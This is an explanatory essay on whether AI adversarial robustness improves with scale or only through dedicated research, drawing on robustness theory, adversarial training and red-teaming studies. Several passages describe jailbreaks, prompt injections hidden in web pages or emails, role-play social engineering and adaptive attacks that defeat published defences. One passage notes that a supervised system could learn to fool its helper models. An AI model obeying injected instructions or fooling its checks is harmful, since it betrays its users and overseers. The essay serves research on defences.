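# Whether capable AI will become robust through scale or only through dedicated research

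## What "robust" means and what the dispute is about

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. A system can do much worse on these inputs than on ordinary ones. The best image classifiers correctly name nearly every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories such as "dog" and "truck". But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) noted that the best-defended classifiers until then got barely 70% right when an attacker could change each pixel very slightly.

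Researchers have studied this weakness in neural networks since about 2013. Some expect it to fade as systems grow larger and more capable, as many other weaknesses have. Others expect it to stay until people work on it directly, and a few doubt that even this will be enough. Part of the disagreement is about what "robustness comes with scale" means. Scale here is the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the computing power used to train it.

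### Average-case and worst-case performance

Machine-learning researchers score a system with a loss function L, a number that is low when the output is right and high when it is wrong. Write f for the system, x for an input and y for the correct output. Average-case performance is then the expected loss

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over examples from some fixed source, usually the one that supplied the training data. Estimating it is easy: a few hundred or a few thousand random examples give a good figure.

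For worst-case performance, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula:

E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In the CIFAR-10 case above, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The inner maximum is the most damage that any change in S can do to a given picture, and the formula averages this maximum over all the pictures. "Worst-case" therefore describes only the change made to each picture, since the pictures themselves are still drawn at random.

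Since S normally includes changing nothing, the loss under attack can't be lower than the ordinary loss. A gap between the two is normal, and the dispute is about its size. The formula also assumes that the change doesn't alter the right answer. If the attacker alters a horse until it no longer looks like a horse, it isn't an error for the classifier to label it as something else.

In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are too many combinations of small changes to try them all. Researchers instead run a search and report the worst change it finds. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper limits, since a better search may find a worse change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between random testing and deliberate search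 with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect, but someone searching for the failure may still find it.

Attack is different from distribution shift, in which inputs differ from the training data without an adversary having chosen them, as with a new camera, snow on a road sign, or a market crash. Shift changes the source of the examples but does not add a maximum to the formula. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as separate problems but suggests that work on adversaries may also help with rare events.

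### Attackers and how researchers score them

An attack figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Goals vary by attacker. A malware author, for example, needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless one is flagged as malicious. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker has the model's internal parameters, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The set S, money and computing time limit what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule they take from cryptography, because nobody can count on keeping a design secret.

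Attackers don't have to keep their changes small when they target a language model. A jailbreak can be any text that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model obeys it when reading the material for its user.

The usual score is the attack success rate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, look only at the examples that a model classified correctly before the attack, and count the share that it gets wrong afterwards. Leaving out the examples that it got wrong anyway keeps plain incompetence out of the figure. Image researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. With this definition of attack success the two convert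 easily:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy, facing an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, has a robust accuracy of 57%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that such numbers should not be compared across threat models. Results can vary widely even for a single model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures that the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. Where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 80% within ten, so presumably some targets were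 easy to break and others very hard. Success rates should therefore be reported with the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break within one attempt for its tests of chemical and biological misuse.

The attack must also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs or tunes it against the particular defence under test. Otherwise a defence may look strong only because older attacks do not suit it. Some defences, for example, disrupt the signal that automated attacks use to find harmful inputs, but those inputs still work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

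### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model, labels each attacked input with the correct answer, and trains the model on these pairs. The developer then repeats the process, because the retrained model has different weak points.

For image classifiers the attack step is usually projected gradient descent. One step of it looks like this:

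new x = project( old x + α · sign of ∇L )

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small distance α in that direction, brings the picture back inside S if it has left, and repeats. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked picture. The attack step approximates the inner maximum of the worst-case formula, and the training step lowers the outer average. If the worst-case loss came close to zero, almost no permitted attack would work, and Mądry and colleagues valued the approach for this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the changes in S, and a developer can rely on it only if the search comes close to the true worst case.

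Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration of this loop with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a regular one. Howe and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on text. They searched for short strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) that change a model's classification when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model on the results.

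### Four claims under one slogan

The strongest version of the claim that robustness arrives with scale is that a bigger model, trained in the ordinary way, will resist attack. Results conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, which is a model that scores the answers of other models. The middle size was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger vision models were steadily more robust, with attack success falling by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that figure averages six tests, which include random perturbations and two stock collections of corrupted or stylised pictures. Nobody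 had tuned these inputs to fool the models. By the definitions above, much of the trend therefore concerns distribution shift, and it is weak evidence about how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

A more modest claim is that larger models make defences work better, although somebody still has to build those defences. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without safety training, but that they learned from fewer examples in adversarial training, though this took more computing power. Something similar may hold for reasoning time, the computing power a model uses while it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reported that extra reasoning time can make a model much more robust, provided that training has first taught it to apply its security rules to attacked inputs. If this claim is right, scale makes dedicated work more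 valuable but does little for developers who skip that work.

Some people expect commercial pressure and AI research labour, rather than model size, to make AI robust in time. Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, set out the reasoning in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Few people were then losing large sums through AI vulnerabilities, but once much of the economy runs on AI, spending on robustness could rival all of today's spending on information security. AI systems that automate research would also make the work cheaper, though Gleave and colleagues concede that the same systems would help attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that incentives alone will be enough, because competition rewards the firm that ships first. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in haste to keep up with a rival, and whose two crashes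 killed 346 people.

The words "in time" are important here. Gleave and colleagues gave a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), 45% that they solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever does. On those odds, the most likely outcome is a fix that comes too late to protect the systems people use while building transformative AI. The claim also concedes part of the dispute to the other side, since it assumes that robustness takes research and adds only that somebody else will fund it.

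The remaining version of the dispute is about the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance. Both might improve while the gap stays the same or grows, and Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the slopes of the two trends. The gap matters because people decide what to entrust to a system by watching how it ordinarily performs, and even a Go program of superhuman strength has lost nearly every game to an opponent trained to exploit it.

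Whether the gap between ordinary error and error under attack is shrinking depends on how it is measured. Suppose that ordinary error falls from 10% to 1% while error under attack falls from 60% to 40%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 39, but the ratio of the two error rates grows from 6 to 40. Ordinary accuracy cannot pass 100%, so once it is near that limit, any gain in robustness narrows the gap in points, and such narrowing shows little. Comparing the computing power used by attacker and defender is more informative. When both doubled their computing power in experiments by Howe and colleagues, the attacker came out ahead at every model size, though by less as the models grew.

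### What would count as solved

Gleave and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. They count robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. Under this standard, an attacker could still trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade indefinitely. An attacker could even divert most of a system's resources for a while, as long as the harm was temporary and attackers eventually ran out of such tricks.

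AI companies have started to grade attacks in a similar way. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones. The word "practically" matters too. Britain's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records that, for some models, experts now take longer to find them. If the bar is no successful attacks, all those systems fail. Under the low bar, the verdict depends on what the expert's time costs and what the attacker gets for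 it.

A stricter bar is to match humans, which need not mean a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people reach only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original labels. Meeting one bar does not guarantee meeting the other. A classifier may mislabel a third of attacked pictures without endangering anyone. And a system as hard to fool as a person might still allow a catastrophe, since people fall for fraudsters and cults, and an attacker with a copy of an AI system can practice on it thousands of times before trying the real one.

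Forecasters need an answer to judge whether the powerful systems they expect will also be exploitable. The question is more pressing for designers of safety plans, because many plans rely on helper models, which are AI systems that train, judge or check another AI system. Such a plan can fail if the supervised system learns to fool its helper. Funders need to know which claim is true, because if size alone brings robustness, they can spend their money elsewhere. If size only makes defences more effective, someone has to pay for the defences, and if industry will do that, the case for safety funding depends on what industry leaves undone.

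## The case that robustness comes with capability

Some people hope robustness will come with capability because they think attacks exploit a model's failure to learn the right concepts. A few invisible changes to the pixels can make a classifier call a dog a truck. No child would make that mistake, because a child knows what a dog is, whereas the classifier seems to have learned only something that usually goes along with dogs. On this view, a system that had learned what a dog is would no longer be fooled. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who disagrees, wrote on Reddit under the name ARGleave that many believers in scale hold some version of this view, expecting a network that matches people on ordinary inputs to get "human-level robustness for free, as the network learns the right representation".

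### Failures as gaps in understanding

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Gleave and colleagues, lists incompetence among the main reasons current systems are vulnerable. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, struggles with positions that require careful counting, so perhaps it is more surprising that it beats people at all than that it sometimes loses. The argument implies that today's systems only imitate intelligence, that truly intelligent ones are decades away, and that many of these weaknesses will be gone by the time they arrive. Gleave and colleagues found this plausible but were deeply uncertain, and they expected it to appeal most to people who think transformative AI is far off. For someone who expects transformative AI soon, the argument works only if systems also gain the missing understanding soon.

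Humans are the best evidence that a learning system can resist these attacks. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, an early believer in scaling, points out in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that researchers have had little success making adversarial pictures that fool people. To cause a serious error, they have to distort the picture so heavily that the error means little. Gleave and colleagues reply that people may have such weak spots too, and that nobody has found them because experiments on humans are expensive and the brain is still a black box. Attackers face few such obstacles with neural networks.

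Another argument comes from the record of scaling. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) granted that more computing power and data had solved problems that over a decade of research had not. But Gwern notes that adversarial examples are among the few problems from 2013 and 2014 that deep learning still has.

One reason may be that many adversarial failures come from features that do help a network classify correctly. Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by a faint texture that people can't see. If dogs in new pictures also have the texture, using it improves the network's test scores, but an attacker can change the texture without changing the dog. Gwern believes in scaling but accepts that the shortcuts networks learn are "genuinely effective" and hold up on new data from the same source. Training for better average-case performance therefore does not discourage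 their use.

Understanding may also help against some attacks but not others. Gleave expects gibberish appended to a prompt to stop working on a model with the right representation and enough adversarial training. Social engineering, such as talking a model into playing a character who would answer the forbidden question, might work better on more capable models, because they pick up more of the spurious correlations in their training data.

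### The size of the systems that failed

Believers in scale also object that researchers have mostly attacked small systems. By one guess, KataGo has around 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, 17,500 times as many. If no method can make small networks robust, then years of failed attempts to defend them are to be expected and are no evidence about large networks.

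Parameter counts are a poor way to compare models across different tasks, however. Go is a narrow domain, and KataGo is already large enough to play it far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues) argues that Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the programs are so strong and the game is adversarial by nature. The paper's attackers still beat the defended programs. The argument about broken defences also has a gap, because large networks could still need defences even if no defence works for small ones. In comparisons of image classifiers, extra training data protected against attacks much less than adversarial training did.

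When researchers have varied model size directly, robustness has improved only weakly. Howe and colleagues tested language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which Gleave, a co-author, conceded were small. On spam detection, the attack success rate fell from around 90% to 10%, but only with a roughly thousandfold increase in size, and there was little trend on some other tasks.

Someone who believes that scale brings robustness can always answer that 12 billion parameters is still too few. Unless they name a sufficient size in advance, no failure can refute the claim. One mathematical result does suggest a size.

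### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, and Mark Sellke proved the result in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns the smoothness of a fitted function, which they measure by its Lipschitz constant L. This is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 1, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. If L is 50, the same step can move the output by as much as 0.5. A small L therefore limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change.

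Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has partly memorised them, then roughly

L ≥ √(nd / p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the constants, a model with 50,000 parameters has an L of at least 55. With 1.5 million parameters the floor is about 10, and it takes 154 million to bring it down to 1. Memorising the examples takes about n parameters, but memorising them smoothly takes about d times as many.

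The proof is a counting argument. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which *The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes as a key ingredient. For such data, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, and it stays closer when each input contains more numbers. It can therefore fit random noise in the labels only by chance, and the probability that a given function does so on all n examples shrinks roughly like e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent on the order of e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

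Bubeck (2021) predicted from this result on Twitter that a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need at least 100 billion parameters to have a chance of good robustness guarantees. The rough formula gives a similar figure, since multiplying about 1.3 million pictures by 150,000 numbers per picture gives about 200 billion. Gwern concludes that image models are at least a hundred times too small, and that a language model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters.

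Gwern also gives a geometric argument for why size should matter. A network divides the possible inputs into regions with flat boundaries, but the true boundary between "dog" and "truck" is curved. With few flat pieces, the fit is crude, and many pictures lie close to a misplaced boundary. Adversarial training moves some of the pieces but leaves a great many others in place. Fitting the curve closely requires many more pieces, and therefore many more parameters.

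The law does not show that large models will be robust, though. *Paper Analysis* (2023), a blog post on the proof, describes it as an upper limit on robustness that rises as parameters are added. A model can stay far below the limit, because the law does not guarantee that training will find the smooth function even when one exists. Bubeck called the interpretation "fairly speculative". When asked whether the steepest slope anywhere was the right measure of robustness, he said no. He explained that it was a natural stand-in that the mathematics could handle, and that the law is false for the average slope. The law fits jailbreaks even less well, since the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt instead of changing it slightly.

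The enormous sizes also depend on the assumption that the data are isoperimetric. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and obtains a floor of order √(n/p), without the factor d. In the CIFAR-10 example, this reduces the size needed to bring the floor down to 1 from 154 million parameters to 50,000, which is no more than memorising takes anyway. The required size can therefore differ by a factor of thousands depending on whether real pictures or text are close enough to isoperimetric.

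It is unclear whether the law covers large language models. It applies only to a model that has fitted its training data more closely than the noise allows, and Gwern remarks that training a model like GPT-3 until it makes no errors on its training data would be impossibly expensive. Even if the law does apply, the floor depends on the ratio of data to parameters, n/p. Developers usually increase both together, because this gives the best ordinary performance for the money, and if both double, the floor stays the same. This fits Gwern's reading of the evidence, that adversarial examples seem to weaken with parameter count but not necessarily with ordinary, compute-optimal scaling.

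Gwern therefore proposes a different kind of scaling, in which models of perhaps 100 trillion parameters are trained on a small, varied set of texts. The training would use large step sizes that change repeatedly, to push the model out of solutions based on memorising. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, but predicts that such a model would be immune to adversarial attack. The model would do badly for most of its training and remember few facts, so a company that watches the usual benchmarks would probably abandon it early. If Gwern is right, robustness does come with size, but not through the way developers are scaling models now.

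### A theorem about learning from examples in the prompt

A newer result is about language models directly. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In their mathematical setting, a task is a hidden list of d weights. The prompt contains N examples, each giving some inputs and their weighted sum plus noise, and the model must predict the sum for a new input. An adversary may shift the mix of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. For a simplified, single-layer version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, they derive

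worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

where C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the width of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate one piece of the prompt to another. Zhang and colleagues use m as their measure of capacity. They conclude that the largest shift a model can safely withstand grows with √m, so that a model with heads four times as wide tolerates a shift twice as large. In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5.

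The formula supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Wider heads shrink only the penalty that contains m, so with a fixed number of examples, the other penalty eventually sets the limit and the guaranteed safe shift stops growing. The role of capacity is also partly assumed. The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the model's best prediction does not contain m, and the factor √(d/m) comes from assumptions about how sensitivity scales with the heads. They checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but this can't show that the assumptions hold for real models.

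Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 real language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify texts as safe or unsafe, or as positive or negative, after seeing a few labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. A model's score was the largest share of wrong labels at which it still got more than 70% of answers right. Among the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the score with eight examples rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 7-billion model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion one, 0.57 against 0.60. They attributed this to the smaller model having more layers.

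A score near 0.6 is odd, because a model that learned from the examples should start giving wrong answers once more than half of the labels are wrong. A model that keeps answering correctly is presumably ignoring the examples and relying on what it already knew about safe and unsafe text. That may be useful, but it isn't the kind of learning the theorem describes. The scoring also gives about zero to any model with less than 70% accuracy on clean examples, however well it resists attack, which helps explain the strong correlation (0.90) between clean accuracy and robustness across the 21 models.

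Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative stress test and leave real adversarial prompts to later work. Corrupting a share of the labels is very different from searching for the most damaging prompt. The result makes it plausible that larger models handle bad examples better, but it has little bearing on jailbreaks.

### Money, AI researchers and the example of cryptography

Robustness could also come with capability indirectly, through commercial pressure and AI research labour. Software security offers a precedent. Most major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious vulnerabilities, as Gleave and colleagues note, but years of work have made them too hard for most attackers to find. AI robustness could attract far more effort, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that spending on it might one day rival a nation's defence budget.

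Attackers gain too, partly because AI can also do research for them. In the 2024 talk, Gleave observed that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, which leaves the balance roughly unchanged. Defenders need something to break this symmetry if they are to win, such as a defence that is hard to discover but extremely hard to defeat once discovered.

Cryptography seems to have found lasting defences after many failures. For most of its history, codebreakers kept up with codemakers, and in the Second World War the Allies and Germany each read many of the other's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, was still secure in practice when Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2023, after two decades of scrutiny. By analogy, the repeated failure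 of defences for AI systems doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

The comparison with ciphers makes AI look better than it should in at least two ways. Lengthening a key by one bit takes the defender almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try. Adversarial training has not given defenders a similar advantage so far. In Gleave's experiments, doubling the computation an attacker needed meant doubling the defender's, and the defender was already using orders of magnitude more. A cipher also has an exact definition of success, whereas nobody has written down exactly which answers a language model should refuse to give. In reply to a question, Gleave agreed that this is partly why new attacks keep appearing.

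Although cryptography is a hopeful example, it also shows that a defence can hold for years and still be open to a new kind of attacker. RSA, one of the encryption methods that protect the internet, had held up against ordinary computers when its keys were long enough. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody had yet built one. A robust AI system might likewise stay robust only until attackers have better AI.

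Cryptographers' next step is more encouraging for the optimists. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, although no machine could yet break RSA at the key lengths in use. The standards were ready because people had worked for years on a threat that had not yet arrived, and the economic argument depends on somebody doing the same for AI.

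## The case that robustness has to be worked for

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average loss, and an error that occurs once in ten million inputs adds almost nothing to that average. People who think robustness needs dedicated work usually start by arguing that a company can therefore improve its model for years by standard measures and leave such errors in place.

### Rare errors and deliberate search

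In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which a highly accurate network still made errors close to typical inputs. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, in a space of 500 dimensions, and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a standard network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then searched for errors by sliding points along their own sphere, which leaves the right answer unchanged, and found them. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas no two of 10,000 random points were closer together than 1.25.

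They also studied a simpler network, where they could tell directly from 500 key numbers whether it made any errors. When they started it from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, an attacker could find errors again.

In the same experiments, the simpler network, trained from scratch, still had errors after a million points but reached a perfect solution with 50 million. A defender of scale can cite this as a case where more data solved the problem, but the standard network trained on just as much data and kept its errors. The simpler network had a form that suited spheres, and nobody knows the equivalent form for recognising dogs.

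Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this task the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

z / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a bell curve's tail contains the error rate. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives z = 2.3 and a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives z = 5.2 and a distance of 0.23. Ordinary errors have become 100,000 times rarer, but the attacker has to move a point only about twice as far.

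But real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The bound also concerns only how near an error is, and a nearby error may still be hard to find. Believers in scale can therefore hope that attacks become too hard to carry out even if some errors remain.

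### The balance between attack and defence

Whether attacks become impractical depends on how fast attackers improve. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues say the natural default is for the balance between attack and defence to stay constant, because advances in machine learning tend to help both sides. They would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but find it very plausible that newer attacks would.

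This is a starting assumption, and the two sides need not improve at the same rate. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the balance shifts when one side is more capable. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, using methods that imitate human attackers, such as role-play and emotional appeals. They first removed the attackers' safety training, since models that have it often refuse to attack. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score and dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

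Both camps can use this result. If attackers and defenders upgrade together, the gap between them stays the same and so, presumably, does the success rate. If only defenders upgrade, attackers fall behind, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers may become ineffective against future models. But human attackers can use AI tools, and a system that stays in service for years will face attackers with newer models than its own. The forecast also covers only human-style attacks. Automated searches with access to a model's parameters find unnatural strings of text that people often miss.

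In these tests, four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. Later Llama models were more capable but lost this advantage, so the robustness gained through dedicated work did not carry over automatically to the next generation.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Better ordinary performance can even make a system easier to attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a small artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. The other features are only weakly related to the class. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each a random number with standard deviation 1, centred on +0.03 for class +1 and on −0.03 for class −1.

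The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the random spread from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the centre at +0.03 or −0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that relies on the feature that is right 95% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

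An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can't turn a +1 into a −1, so the reliable feature stays reliable. But the attacker can shift the centre of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, and their average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time.

A cleverer classifier can't avoid this problem. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary examples. In 5% of those examples, the reliable feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all ordinary examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. Under attack, the two kinds of feature disagree in the same way in 95% of examples, but now the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these examples from the ordinary ones where the features disagree, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19%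 of the total.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |
| Any classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 95% |

More data doesn't help here, since even a classifier built with perfect knowledge of how the examples arise would use the weak features. For a simple type of classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives less than 1% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gives the results in the last row of the table. The model therefore supports the need for dedicated work, although adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points.

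One reply is that the attacker has changed the right answer. With the numbers above, someone who knew how the examples arise but didn't know about the attacker would give odds of more than three million to one that a typical attacked example belongs to the other class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) therefore does not count these as proper adversarial examples, though it acknowledges that other definitions lead to other conclusions. This reply is less convincing for pictures, because users still want the classifier to recognise a dog after an attacker has altered textures that they can't see.

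*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer for every permitted change to the input. If the definition instead lets the answer change when the correct answer does, the conflict disappears in principle, though it can remain when training data are limited.

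Another reply is that, unlike in the toy model, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for real pictures, because people recognise them accurately and don't notice the usual attacks. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* and trace the conflict to a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training sacrificed less ordinary accuracy as they added labelled pictures. Adding pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier to adversarial training also improved accuracy, both with and without attacks. They proved that this method removes the conflict entirely in a simple linear setting without noise.

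More data does not always help, though. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy with few training examples but reduced it with many. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can widen the difference in how well robust and ordinary models generalize.

Believers in scale can best reply that accuracy and robustness conflict because the classifiers are too simple. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. If the attacker can move an input by a distance ε, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth. Defending against a weaker attacker therefore sacrifices less accuracy. But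 the robust boundary comes from minimising the loss under attack, so the theorem describes what a flexible model can achieve with adversarial training and gives no reason to expect robustness without it. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the finite-data version would also need a number of examples with thousands of digits.

In practice robust image classifiers still give up some ordinary accuracy, a cost that *VanillaBench* (2026) sets out to measure.

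### Whether people can be fooled

People are weaker evidence that understanding brings robustness if slightly altered pictures can fool them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers at once, then showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. People made more mistakes than when the same alterations were added upside down, so poorer picture quality was not the only cause. With unlimited time, they generally saw the pictures correctly.

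Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lacked, may protect people who have time to look. Or, they suggest, people may be just as vulnerable as the networks, but to different alterations, which an attacker can't find by experimenting on networks without feedback connections.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the original showed something else. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but slight, and they rarely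 misidentified altered pictures outright. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial cues such as colour.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by designing the alterations with adversarially trained networks. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers designed an alteration to make people see one of nine animal categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect.

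These alterations were not tiny, since spread evenly over the picture they would come to about 20 steps out of 255 for each colour value. If most viewers now see a bird where there was a dog, perhaps the picture has become one of a bird. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes smaller attacks, within the usual limit of 8 steps, that fooled a classifier and fairly often changed what people saw as well. A defender of scale can fairly say that people mostly change their answer when the picture has changed in a way that matters.

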